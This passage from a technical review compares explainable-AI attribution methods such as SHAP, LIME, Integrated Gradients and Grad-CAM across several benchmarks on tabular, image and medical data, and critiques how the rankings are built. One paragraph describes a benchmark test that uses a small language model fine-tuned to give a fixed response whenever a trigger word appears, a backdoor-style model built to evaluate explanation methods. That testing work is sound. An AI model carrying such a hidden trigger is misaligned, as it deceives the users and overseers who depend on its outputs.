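| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

SHAP appears to be barely better than guessing, but the reason is what the key contains. Take a linear score with two features whose weights are 3 and 1, and an applicant who differs from the baseline by 1 on the first feature and by 10 on the second. The coefficients are (3, 1), so the first feature ranks higher. The contributions to the score are 3 × 1 and 1 × 10, or (3, 10), so the second ranks higher. SHAP returns contributions. It is exactly right about them here, and its agreement with the key on the top feature is zero. A key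 made of contributions would have reversed the result, with SHAP near the top and the gradient near the bottom. (Han and colleagues' model-recovery test separates the methods in the same way.)

The perfect score for Integrated Gradients is surprising because the method normally returns contributions too. Captum, the library that OpenXAI uses, multiplies the average gradient by the difference between input and baseline by default, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation page, but OpenXAI turns this multiplication off. In a logistic regression with weights w and predicted probability p, the gradient is p(1 − p)w, a positive multiple of w at every point on the path. The average gradient therefore ranks the features exactly as the coefficients do, which guarantees a score of 1.000. With the multiplication on and a baseline of zero, the method would rank the features exactly as gradient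 times input does, and that scored 0.205.

LIME's high score also depends on its settings. OpenXAI's version adds a little Gaussian noise, as C-LIME does, so it estimates slopes. The noise test in the last column also favours slopes, so the test's agreement with the key is not independent confirmation.

Neural networks have no coefficients to compare with, so OpenXAI reports only the noise tests for them. On HELOC the order stayed much the same. On German Credit, where most columns are yes-or-no values, gradient times input (0.065) and SHAP (0.063) did better than the gradient (0.056). The methods ranked differently again on stability. For the logistic regression on HELOC, Integrated Gradients was the most stable of the six methods when the input changed slightly, and SmoothGrad was the least stable, even though it agreed perfectly with the coefficients.

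The 2022 edition of the benchmark had a different winner on one measure, sign agreement, for the same dataset and type of model. LIME scored 0.929 and the gradient 0.469, whereas the gradient scores 1.000 in the revision. The gradient of a logistic regression always has the same signs as its coefficients, so the lower score must come from how the benchmark ran or scored the method.

### Networks wired by hand

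Lee and colleagues avoid the doubt about what a model has learned by setting the weights themselves. Each test in XAI-Units isolates one behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. The tabular tests include:

- a plain weighted sum;
- conflicting features, where a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of a number, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring;
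- interacting features, where a yes-or-no feature determines the weight of a number;
- pertinent negatives, where a value of zero matters, as with a heart rate of zero;
- features that add the same amount to the score of every class and so have no effect on the predicted probabilities;
- logical rules built from AND, OR and NOT.

Where an exact answer exists, it is found by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, and a method's score is its mean squared error against that answer. Lee and colleagues ran each test on the hand-wired network and on an ordinary network trained on the same data, with 1,000 test points and five repetitions. All methods did well on the weighted sum. The table shows their errors on two harder tests.

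| Method | Conflict, hand-wired | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-wired | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| LIME (linear regression) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
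| LIME (lasso) | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 |

When features conflict, Shapley value sampling clearly outperforms the other methods on the hand-wired network but has no lead on the trained one. When features interact, the gradient-based methods score perfectly on the hand-wired network but not on the trained one. On trained networks, the gaps between the best methods are well within the variation across repetitions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-wired conflict reduces the gradients inside the network to zero, so gradient-based methods assign no importance to either feature, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. If so, which method performs best depends on how the network is wired as well as on how it behaves.

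KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, but on conflicting features the error of one is more than eight times that of the other. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's difficulties to its linear surrogate, but that can't be the whole reason. Given enough samples, the surrogate's weighting makes its coefficients equal the Shapley values even for a non-linear model. With the same baseline, the gap must come largely from how each method approximates the values. The benchmark therefore compares particular software settings as much as methods.

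The hand-wired tests may be best suited to checking software. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on the features that cannot affect the probabilities, while several other methods had none. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the wrong output. When they applied the step to the raw class scores, as DeepLIFT's inventors recommend, the error fell to zero.

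XAI-Units also includes a text test that uses a small language model fine-tuned to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears. With the most reliable version of the model, removing one word at a time assigned all the credit to the trigger. Shapley value sampling assigned it 67 per cent, LIME 37, KernelSHAP 14 and Integrated Gradients 4. A less reliable version gave the same order with much lower scores. The result is good evidence about trigger words, but the test suits a method that removes one word at a time, because the model's response depends on the presence of one word.

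### Patterns instead of exact numbers

An answer key with exact values favours methods that share its definition of importance. For the product x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), setting one feature at a time to zero gives (6, 6), and a key built that way would count SHAP's (3, 3) as wrong. *Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by testing only for patterns. For example, if a model treats cough and fever symmetrically, the two should get equal credit, whatever the amount. If a network for handwritten digits ignores the always-black pixels at the edge, an explanation should not highlight them.

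The benchmark applies more than 22 tests, taken from earlier papers, to more than 16 methods. It leaves out any test for which two opposite explanations could both be correct. Each method runs once with its default settings, because many data scientists use the software that way. It gets a score between 0 and 1 on each test.

No method passed every test. Belaid and colleagues therefore combine the scores into five categories and then into one overall score, which favours methods that do better on average. The overall score depends on which tests earlier authors happened to publish. A practitioner whose model has strongly correlated features would learn more from the test for correlation than from the overall score. The tests are also more lenient because they accept any explanation that fits a pattern, so both (3, 3) and (6, 6) pass a test of symmetry.

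### A benchmark whose author proposed the winner

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) presents a new attribution method and a benchmark on which it does best. The method filters the gradient, then multiplies it by the input. To build the filter, it finds the directions in which the gradients at all training examples are usually large. The filter strengthens the gradient for the example being explained along those directions and drops the rest. The attribution of feature j is (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)(gM)ⱼ, where g is the gradient, x̄ is the average input and M is the filter.

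The benchmark has three tasks with 5,000 examples, 20 features and three classes. In each, the label is the class with the highest score after the addition of some noise:

- In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of five features.
- In the sparse task, they are sin(x₀) + x₁², x₂x₃ + x₄ and cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃².
- In the interaction task, they are x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄.

All other features are irrelevant to the label. The answer key is the absolute value of the true score's slope times the feature's deviation from the average. The table gives the rank correlation with the answer key and, in brackets, the share of credit given to irrelevant features.

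| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 (0.066) | 0.516 (0.244) | 0.534 (0.402) |
| SHAP | 0.642 (0.160) | 0.511 (0.409) | 0.466 (0.496) |
| LIME | 0.696 (0.172) | 0.358 (0.619) | 0.230 (0.629) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 (0.245) | 0.403 (0.453) | 0.432 (0.526) |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 (0.299) | 0.400 (0.461) | 0.431 (0.536) |

AGOP-IxG leads on both measures in every task, and takes at most 0.1 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for SHAP. On these measures, LIME is second on the linear task and last on the other two, as one would expect from a method that fits a straight line. On a third measure, the share of the most important features found, LIME leads on the linear task (0.915 against 0.895) and SHAP leads on the sparse task by 0.001.

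Faber's objection applies to this key because the key comes from the rule behind the data, not from the trained network. Katakam reports that the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on their training data although some labels were random, so they must have memorised those labels, possibly with the help of irrelevant features. If the networks did use irrelevant features, a faithful explanation should give those features some credit. A filter that removes this credit would make the explanation match the key better but describe the network less accurately.

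A classifier can get every label right and still not match the key. Adding 5x₀ to all three scores would leave every label the same but make x₀ much more important in the key. The data therefore don't determine which version the network learns.

Katakam also ran the remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test on two real datasets. AGOP-IxG came last of five methods on Adult Income and third on Credit Card Default, with differences of at most 0.01 between methods. Katakam argues that the test measures a ranking over the whole dataset, while AGOP-IxG is designed to explain single predictions. That is reasonable, but there is still no evidence that the method has an advantage on real data.

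The same person often designs both a method and its test, and can favour the method without intending to because the same idea of importance guides both. *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes CLEVR-XAI, an image benchmark on which LRP was among the best of eleven methods. Wojciech Samek, who co-authored the benchmark, had helped to develop LRP.

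### Features that help without being related to the outcome

A suppressor variable has no relationship with the outcome by itself but improves a prediction by correcting another feature. Suppose repayment depends only on regular pay, and the bank's data contains total income (regular pay plus bonus) and the bonus. If bonuses are unrelated to regular pay, the bonus alone does not help predict repayment, but a model can subtract it from total income to recover regular pay exactly.

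Suppose an applicant has an income of £45,000, including a £15,000 bonus, and the average applicant has an income of £35,000, including a £5,000 bonus. Both have regular pay of £30,000, so the model gives them the same score. SHAP assigns credit to the bonus whichever way it fills in missing features. If it fills in each feature separately, income gets +10 and the bonus gets −10. If it fills in likely values instead, and regular pay and bonuses are normally distributed with the same spread, income gets +2.5 and the bonus gets −2.5.

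Whether that is an error depends on what the attribution is meant to explain. People often assume that the features listed as important are connected with the outcome. A bank that assumes this might conclude that bonuses make borrowers riskier, and a doctor might order treatment for a measurement that only corrects for noise in another one. If attributions are meant to identify features connected with the outcome, a method that gives weight to a suppressor has failed, and a benchmark should set the suppressor's correct attribution to zero.

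The opposing view is that the model does use the bonus. With total income fixed, each extra £1,000 of bonus lowers the score, so an explanation that gave the bonus zero would lead to a false prediction about the model. This view is right for the meaning of faithfulness used here. The danger behind the first view is real, but it comes from using an explanation of a model as evidence about the world. The choice also affects rankings, because an answer key that gives suppressors zero counts the gradient as wrong when it correctly matches the model's weights. The question does not arise within a cluster in OpenXAI's generated data, because a suppressor must be correlated with the feature it corrects and the generator makes features within a cluster independent.

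### From toy models to real ones

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-wired networks may not represent performance in the real world, and they found higher errors on trained networks in general. Those errors are hard to interpret, because a trained network may have learned something different from the planted behaviour. In their image test, for example, over 94 per cent of the credit fell on the object for a convolutional network trained on balanced backgrounds, against about 70 per cent for a vision transformer. The scores alone can't show whether the methods work less well on transformers or whether this transformer relied more on the background.

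Planted rules may also be simpler than those in real data. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a comparison that uses only synthetic data, warns that the true explanation in a real graph may not be a compact local shape like a house or a cycle.

Failures on toy models carry over to real ones when they follow from a method's formula. Gradient times input gives zero to any feature whose value is zero, whatever the model, so it will miss a heart rate of zero in a hospital's network as well as in a hand-wired one. By contrast, the zero gradients in the conflict test came from one way of wiring a network, and the same methods did much better on a network whose wiring came from training. Successes carry over less reliably, because a real model may combine interactions, correlated features and flat regions that the tests examine one at a time.

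## How rankings change across image models and datasets

For real image networks, there are no known correct explanations to compare against, but researchers can still check whether a ranking of explanation methods holds when the network or dataset changes. If it does, users can rely on a published ranking instead of testing the methods themselves. Three large benchmarks have tested this. Two found that rankings change a great deal between networks and between datasets, while the third found that they mostly stay the same.

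### Meta-Rank's 26 test cases

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares eight methods: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM's heatmap. The methods explain predictions from six convolutional networks on four datasets, one each of everyday objects (ImageNet), food, satellite images and scenes. The benchmark leaves out vision transformers because most of the methods were designed for convolutional networks.

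A removal test compares explanation methods by measuring the network's accuracy as pixels are deleted, starting with either the highest-ranked (MoRF) or the lowest-ranked (LeRF). According to the supplement to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, three networks cover ImageNet, food and satellite images, two more cover only satellite images, and two cover scenes. That makes 13 pairs of network and dataset, or 26 test cases when each pair is tested with both removal orders.

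Duan and colleagues compared the rankings with Spearman correlations and called a correlation strong if it was above 0.8.

| What changes | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

Both strong correlations between networks were for the same pair, ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on food images. The rankings of individual methods changed a lot. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, LRP was the worst method for Inception-v4 on ImageNet but did much better for the other two networks on the same photographs. Guided backpropagation did very well for VGG-19 on ImageNet but came third from last for the same network on food images.

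The 0.8 threshold is strict for a list of eight methods. Swapping only the first and fourth lowers the correlation to 0.79. Two random orderings of eight methods would correlate above 0.8 only about 1 per cent of the time, so 5 out of 18 is far more than chance would produce. The counts show that rankings are rarely similar enough to carry over from one case to another, but they do not show that the rankings are unrelated.

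The ranking changed much less within a single training run. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the satellite images. In both removal orders, the final ranking differed from those at 100 and 150 passes in only one respect. Random measurement error would have changed the order of the methods here too, so it probably doesn't account for the differences between networks. Late checkpoints of one run are nearly the same network, though, so a second run from a different random start would be a harder test.

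Duan and colleagues also repeated four cases with ROAD, the removal test that fills deleted pixels from their neighbours, and again found no strong correlations. This is weaker evidence against ROAD than it seems, because Rong and colleagues had themselves reported correlations of only about 0.6 between the two removal orders, which would not count as strong here either. More surprisingly, accuracy under ROAD often fell faster when the pixels ranked lowest by Integrated Gradients, gradient times input or DeepLIFT were removed first. Duan and colleagues count this as evidence against ROAD, but poor pixel rankings from the attribution methods would produce the same pattern.

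### From 26 rankings to one leaderboard

Meta-Rank merges its rankings by counting wins. Let P be the share of the 26 cases in which method A ranks above method B. The benchmark then looks for scores such that

score(A) − score(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

For example, if A ranks above B in 20 cases and below it in 6, the gap should be ln(20/6) = 1.20. If each ranks higher in 13 cases, the gap should be zero.

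| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Inverting the formula converts each gap into a win rate. The 0.25 gap between first and second place corresponds to gradient times input winning about 56 per cent of cases, or 14 or 15 out of 26. The gap between first place and the plain gradient corresponds to a win rate of more than 90 per cent. The leaderboard therefore provides little evidence about which of the top two methods is better, but quite a lot about deconvolution.

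Eight scores cannot in general reproduce all 28 pairwise gaps. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of the cases, the best-fitting scores are equal for all three. The formula also gives an infinite gap when one method wins every case, so in practice it needs a correction.

Duan and colleagues suggest that gradient times input ranks first because its attributions are more stable. Another explanation may be the way the methods were scored. The top three all multiply a gradient, or something close to one, by the input's distance from a baseline, and Picard and colleagues showed for linear models that removal tests that fill in zeros can favour such methods. The ranking also depends on the mix of cases, since 10 of the 26 use satellite images and only 4 use scenes.

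### LATEC and its 20 metrics

The LATEC benchmark, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), covers more methods and metrics. Besides flat images (ImageNet, retina scans and satellite images), it includes volumes (three-dimensional medical scans) and point clouds, which describe a shape as a list of points in space. For each kind of data, it uses three datasets and three networks, one of them a transformer.

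Three of the 17 methods use attention weights and work only on transformers, and the three in the Grad-CAM family were not adapted to point clouds. That leaves 378 combinations of method, network and dataset. Evaluating each combination with 20 metrics gives 7,560 combinations in total, each scored on 50 inputs. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure complexity, which is lower when an explanation concentrates on a few pixels.

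Klein and colleagues first tested whether the metrics agree more than chance would predict. For one method on one network and dataset, each of the 11 faithfulness metrics gives a rank from 1 to 17. If the ranks were random, their standard deviation would be about 4.9. The team used Levene's test, which compares spreads, to check whether the actual ranks were significantly closer together than that. They set the significance level at 10 per cent, so about one test in ten would pass by luck if the ranks were random.

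On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases about KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), they agreed in only about 27 per cent of cases. Even this overstates their agreement, because the figure is an average weighted by the number of metrics. The three complexity metrics almost always agree, which alone can add as much as 15 percentage points.

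On images, Occlusion ranks 3rd on a test that perturbs whole regions and 16th on one that changes the input in much finer steps. The rankings differ because Occlusion also covers whole regions, so the first test largely repeats what the method does. A method can also rank consistently without being good. KernelSHAP does, because most metrics place it near the bottom.

### Expected Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP

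Expected Gradients runs Integrated Gradients with many baselines drawn from a sample of data and averages the results. Klein and colleagues say it consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and stability, and recommend it as a first choice, especially when no baseline is obvious. Their ranks support this for images and volumes but not for point clouds. The table gives average ranks over the 11 faithfulness metrics.

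| Method | Images (17 methods) | Volumes (17 methods) | Point clouds (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | Between 5 and 6 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Middle of the scale | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 |

On point clouds, Expected Gradients ranked slightly below the middle, and it came last of 11 methods for faithfulness on the two networks that are not transformers. On images, it had the worst complexity scores of any method. But the complexity metrics treat every pixel separately, so they give a compact highlighted region a worse score than a few scattered dots. Klein and colleagues advise caution with these metrics.

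LIME moves the other way, from near the bottom on images to the best average rank on point clouds. Klein and colleagues conclude that LIME and KernelSHAP are unsuitable for high-dimensional data. The two methods' average ranks on volume data look too good for that conclusion, but three of the 11 metrics produce the same ranking of all 17 methods there, largely in the order the paper lists them, possibly because the scores were tied. Without those three metrics, LIME averages 11.0, KernelSHAP 10.6 and Expected Gradients 5.5, which fits the conclusion better.

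The results on images may instead be due to the methods' settings. LIME and KernelSHAP each estimated the importance of almost 200 image patches from ten altered copies of an input. No linear fit can recover 200 separate effects from ten observations, and a fresh draw of ten copies will give a different explanation, which would also account for the poor stability scores. But the number of copies can't fully explain the results, because LIME did well on point clouds with ten copies and 1,024 points. The team also used a different type of regression for point clouds, so both the data and the method differ in this comparison.

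In LATEC, a method's name is also an unreliable guide to its performance. KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP all approximate Shapley values, yet on images DeepLIFT SHAP averages 4.8 for faithfulness and KernelSHAP 14.3. The team also added noise averaging to five of the best methods. Neither SmoothGrad nor VarGrad, which takes the variance of noisy gradients, clearly improved faithfulness, although Hooker and colleagues had found large gains from VarGrad.

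Klein and colleagues report that rankings typically generalise well across datasets and architectures within one kind of data. They name two exceptions, the Grad-CAM family and LRP, whose ranks change more than those of other methods when the architecture changes.

### From ImageNet to medical scans

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, including CT scans, tissue slides and photographs of skin. The study used three networks: ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT), and the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The team ranked the methods on each of six metrics, then averaged each method's six ranks. The table shows four of the methods.

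| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CT | ViT, ImageNet | ViT, CT | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 2.17 | 4.00 | 6.17 | 4.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 4.50 | 7.33 | 2.83 | 7.56 |
| Occlusion | 4.00 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 4.44 |
| Gradient | 8.50 | 4.83 | 7.00 | 5.44 | 5.83 | 4.50 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best average of all 11 methods on ImageNet and the worst on CT, while the plain gradient is second worst on ImageNet and joint best on CT. Across all the data, SmoothGrad ranks first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT and occlusion on CLIP.

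Kowsar and colleagues describe ViT and CLIP as the same transformer with different training. To explain the difference between the two models' rankings, they suggest that CLIP's gradients reflect similarity between pictures and captions and carry less information about the boundaries between classes, which would favour occlusion because it needs no gradients. They did not test this explanation. The networks also differ in more than their training, since the ImageNet ViT listed in the supplement cuts pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while CLIP uses 32 by 32.

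The supplement also gives results for each dataset, and they do not match the summary table. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM's average rank is 4.50 in these results, not 2.67 as in the summary, and guided backpropagation leads with 3.83. Grad-CAM averages 8.11 on the three CT datasets, so it still ranks worse there than on ImageNet. Other headline results do change. For ViT, averaging the results over all 11 datasets puts a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad first with 4.4 and Grad-CAM second with 5.1, whereas the summary puts the combination sixth. For CLIP on ImageNet, SmoothGrad is first in the summary but fifth in the per-dataset results.

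Two of the study's six metrics are also supposed to measure different things, the network's confidence and whether its answer is correct, but their values are identical throughout the supplement, so one measurement counts twice. Without the duplicate, Grad-CAM drops from second place to a tie for third on ImageNet with ResNet-50. On most of the medical datasets, Grad-CAM's score on this measurement for ResNet-50 is 0.500 with no variation between images, which suggests that the heatmap or the test did not depend on the image. On two medical datasets, ResNet-50 put practically every image in the same class, so there was little to explain. The study is good evidence that a method's success on ImageNet doesn't guarantee success on medical scans, but its selection guide, which recommends a method for each network and field, needs checking before anyone relies on it.

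### Why one benchmark found stable rankings

Meta-Rank and LATEC both use ImageNet and the same collection of satellite images, so data alone cannot explain why they reach different conclusions. They differ more in what they compare than in the data they use.

| | Meta-Rank | LATEC | ImageNet and medical study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 8 | 17 | 11 |
| Yardstick | One removal test in two orders | 20 metrics | 6 metrics, two with identical values |
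| What it averages before comparing datasets | Images | Images, metrics and networks | Images, metrics and datasets from the same medical field |

Part of the conflict is over wording. In the supplement of Kowsar and colleagues, the ImageNet rankings for ViT and CLIP correlate at 0.66, and nine of the 11 methods move by less than two places. A reader could fairly call that a different order or say that the ranking mostly carries over. Klein and colleagues describe rank differences as minimal but set no threshold like Meta-Rank's 0.8.

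The correlation between two models' rankings can depend heavily on which methods are compared. In the same supplement, the ImageNet rankings for ResNet-50 and ViT have a correlation of only 0.28, mostly because guided backpropagation ranks first on ResNet-50 and last on ViT. Without it, the correlation for the other ten methods is 0.71. Guided backpropagation changes how signals pass backwards through ReLU units. A standard ViT has none, so the method returns the plain gradient, and its insertion and deletion scores on ViT are identical to the gradient's.

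Four of Meta-Rank's eight methods (LRP, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and guided Grad-CAM) depend closely on the network's architecture because they use special backward rules or internal feature maps. LATEC's two exceptions belong to the same group. Rankings will be less stable in a benchmark with many such methods than in one with few, even if both run every test correctly.

The third difference is averaging, and it can make rankings look consistent when they are not. Suppose two networks and two datasets produce these rankings of methods A, B and C:

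| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network X | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Network Y | C, B, A | A, B, C |

For each network, the ranking reverses when the dataset changes. But each method has an average rank of 2 on both datasets, so a table that averages over networks shows no difference between the datasets.

Real cases are less extreme, but averaging still raises correlations. If any two single rankings have a correlation of r, and their disagreements are otherwise unrelated, then the averages of two separate sets of k rankings have a correlation of about

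k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If single rankings have a correlation of r = 0.4, which is weak by Meta-Rank's standard, averages of 11 such rankings have a correlation of 0.88. Each faithfulness average that LATEC compares between datasets covers 11 metrics and three networks, or 33 combinations, and the same calculation gives 0.96. LATEC's stable averages and Meta-Rank's unstable single rankings could therefore come from the same underlying behaviour. LATEC's result is useful for choosing a general default, and Meta-Rank's for choosing a method for one particular network.

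The stage at which a study averages its scores can even change which method ranks first. In its main table, LATEC averages the scores over all networks and datasets and then ranks the methods on each metric. On images, DeepLIFT SHAP gets a better average rank for faithfulness than Expected Gradients this way. When Klein and colleagues rank the methods separately for convolutional networks and transformers, Expected Gradients comes first in both groups.

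### What the averages hide

The three benchmarks share only three methods and rank them differently. Meta-Rank places Integrated Gradients first, the gradient second and guided backpropagation third. On faithfulness for images, LATEC places Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation about equal, with the gradient behind both. For ResNet-50, the summary table of Kowsar and colleagues places the gradient first, guided backpropagation second and Integrated Gradients third. Neither of the other benchmarks tested Expected Gradients, the method LATEC favors.

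A merged score also doesn't show why a method ranks where it does. These are the ranks that were averaged for two of the scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They come from the supplement of Kowsar and colleagues, and the duplicated measurement is shown once.

| Metric | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 5 |
| Deletion | 11 | 4 |
| Restoring top regions of a blurred image | 1 | 4 |
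| Infidelity | 3 | 2 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | 10 | 4 |

Guided backpropagation has a better average than Grad-CAM because it is fairly good at everything. Grad-CAM is the best method for finding which part of an image is enough to restore the prediction, but the worst for finding the pixels whose removal destroys it fastest. Its coarse heatmaps suit the first task because they cover the whole object, along with many pixels that aren't needed for the prediction.

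Averaging over enough metrics and datasets can remove the ranking. Over all 11 datasets in the supplement, the average ranks for ResNet-50 range only from 5.7 for occlusion to 6.6 for Grad-CAM, on a scale with a midpoint of 6. Random ranks would spread at least as widely. The methods behave very differently on single metrics, but their strengths and weaknesses cancel out in the average, so SmoothGrad's overall win on ResNet-50 gives a user almost no information.

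## How rankings change across tabular, text and other data

Controlled comparisons are easier with tables than with photographs. A researcher can add a column, make two columns more correlated or replace the model, and keep everything else the same. Few studies of explanation methods do this. Most run them on many existing datasets and count how often each one performs best.

The largest count of this kind covers 50 tabular datasets. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) trained a neural network and an XGBoost model (an ensemble of decision trees) on each. They compared six methods on the neural networks: LIME, KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the gradient. The last three don't work on tree ensembles, so they compared only the first three on XGBoost. The table gives the share of datasets on which each method came first.

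| Yardstick | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Four faithfulness tests that mask features | Shapley value sampling, over 59% on each | Shapley value sampling, by a similar margin |
| Monotonicity, another faithfulness score | Shapley value sampling 33%, DeepLIFT 32%, LIME 28% | Shapley value sampling, over 70% |
| Infidelity | Gradient 45% | LIME and Shapley value sampling, 38% each |
| Stability | Gradient 52%, Shapley value sampling 38% | Shapley value sampling 62% |
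| Sparseness | LIME 73% | LIME 100% |

Counting first places ignores the size of the lead, which can be tiny. On a dataset of diamond prices, Shapley value sampling beat Integrated Gradients by 0.110 to 0.105 on one masking test, tied with it on another and lost narrowly on a third. The tests also replace masked features with zeros, which favours methods that use zero as their baseline. KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as the winning method, Shapley value sampling, but on the neural networks it came first on at most 12 per cent of datasets in any of the four masking tests. The result therefore supports Shapley value sampling, but not SHAP in general.

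LIME's wins on sparseness are even weaker evidence that its explanations are good, because its surrogate is a sparse linear model that gives most features little or no weight by design. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged explanations to test which scores would worsen, and found that the damaged explanations scored better on sparseness.

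### Number of features

In a 2026 study of three datasets and four types of model, Kim found that agreement between SHAP and LIME depended heavily on the data. The correlation between their feature rankings was 0.92 on Heart Disease, which has 270 patients, and −0.47 on Adult Census, which has 48,842 people. LIME's rankings also became unstable on high-dimensional data, while SHAP's stayed fairly stable throughout. LIME's top-three lists had an average overlap score of 0.52 on that data, where 0.5 means that two lists share two of their three features.

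Kim attributes the contrast to size and dimension, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Adult Census has 14 features before encoding, and Heart Disease has 13. Adult Census becomes high-dimensional only when encoding splits categories such as occupation and country of birth into about a hundred yes-or-no columns.

There is a good reason to expect LIME to struggle with more features. It estimates all its coefficients at once from the same altered copies of the input. If the features vary independently with a spread of 1 and all copies have equal weight, the random error in each coefficient is roughly

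s / √(n − p)

where n is the number of copies, p is the number of features, and s is the size of the part of the output that a linear model cannot fit. With 200 copies, the error is s/13.8 for 10 features, s/10 for 100 and s/3.2 for 190. With more than 200 features, there are too few copies to separate the effects, as in LATEC's image tests. LIME's own software draws 5,000 copies by default, which makes this effect small for a hundred features. But the gaps between attributions also tend to narrow as features multiply, so the same error swaps more places in the ranking.

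*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) compared six explanation methods on random forests. LIME was the least stable on the paper's version of Adult Census, which had 11 features, and the most stable on German Credit, which had 23.

### Exact SHAP for trees

KernelSHAP also fits a linear model to sampled copies, so it has the same weakness as LIME. For some models, SHAP can avoid sampling. The exact calculation usually requires too much computation as the number of features grows. In a talk on tests with known answers, Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) put the practical limit at ten features.

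Trees allow a shortcut for computing Shapley values because each path from the top of a tree to a leaf tests only a few features, and the others can't affect whether an input reaches that leaf. TreeSHAP works through each leaf and combines the results, so its computing time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with each added feature. Linear models have an even simpler shortcut if absent features are filled in independently, because a feature's Shapley value is then its weight times its distance from its average. Neural networks in general have no comparable shortcut.

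Much of SHAP's reputation for stability may therefore come from tree ensembles, which made up three of Kim's four types of model. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used KernelSHAP even for trees, with 200 samples per explanation, on 32 datasets with up to 1,776 features. They changed each input slightly and measured how much its explanation changed. For models with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 90 and 95 per cent, the average change was 1.36 for KernelSHAP and 0.18 for LIME, so LIME was more stable, the opposite of Kim's result.

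LIME was stable in this study but had poor faithfulness. Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by accuracy and measured the correlation between each method's attributions and the effect of altering each feature. For inputs that every model classified correctly, the group averages ranged from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME and from 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP. The settings may explain both LIME's stability and its poor faithfulness. Its neighbourhood was very narrow, and a tree's output is flat between its thresholds, so the slopes LIME estimated may often have been close to zero. Occlusion had the highest correlations, often 0.98 or more, but the researchers point out that it alters features in much the same way as the test does.

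Studies also disagree about stability because they use the word for two different properties. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured both. When the researchers repeated an explanation of the same input, LIME's attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. When they grouped numerical values such as age into ranges, SHAP's attributions changed 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. SHAP is complete, so any change in the output has to appear in its attributions. In LIME, the intercept of the linear model can absorb the change, and people don't read the intercept as part of the explanation.

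### Correlation between features

Adding a correlated column can greatly change an explanation. Kim added an artificial feature with a correlation of 0.9 to the Heart Disease data, and SHAP's top feature fell to seventh place. A model trained on the new table can divide its reliance between the two features, as in the theorem on correlated features, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that SHAP was wrong.

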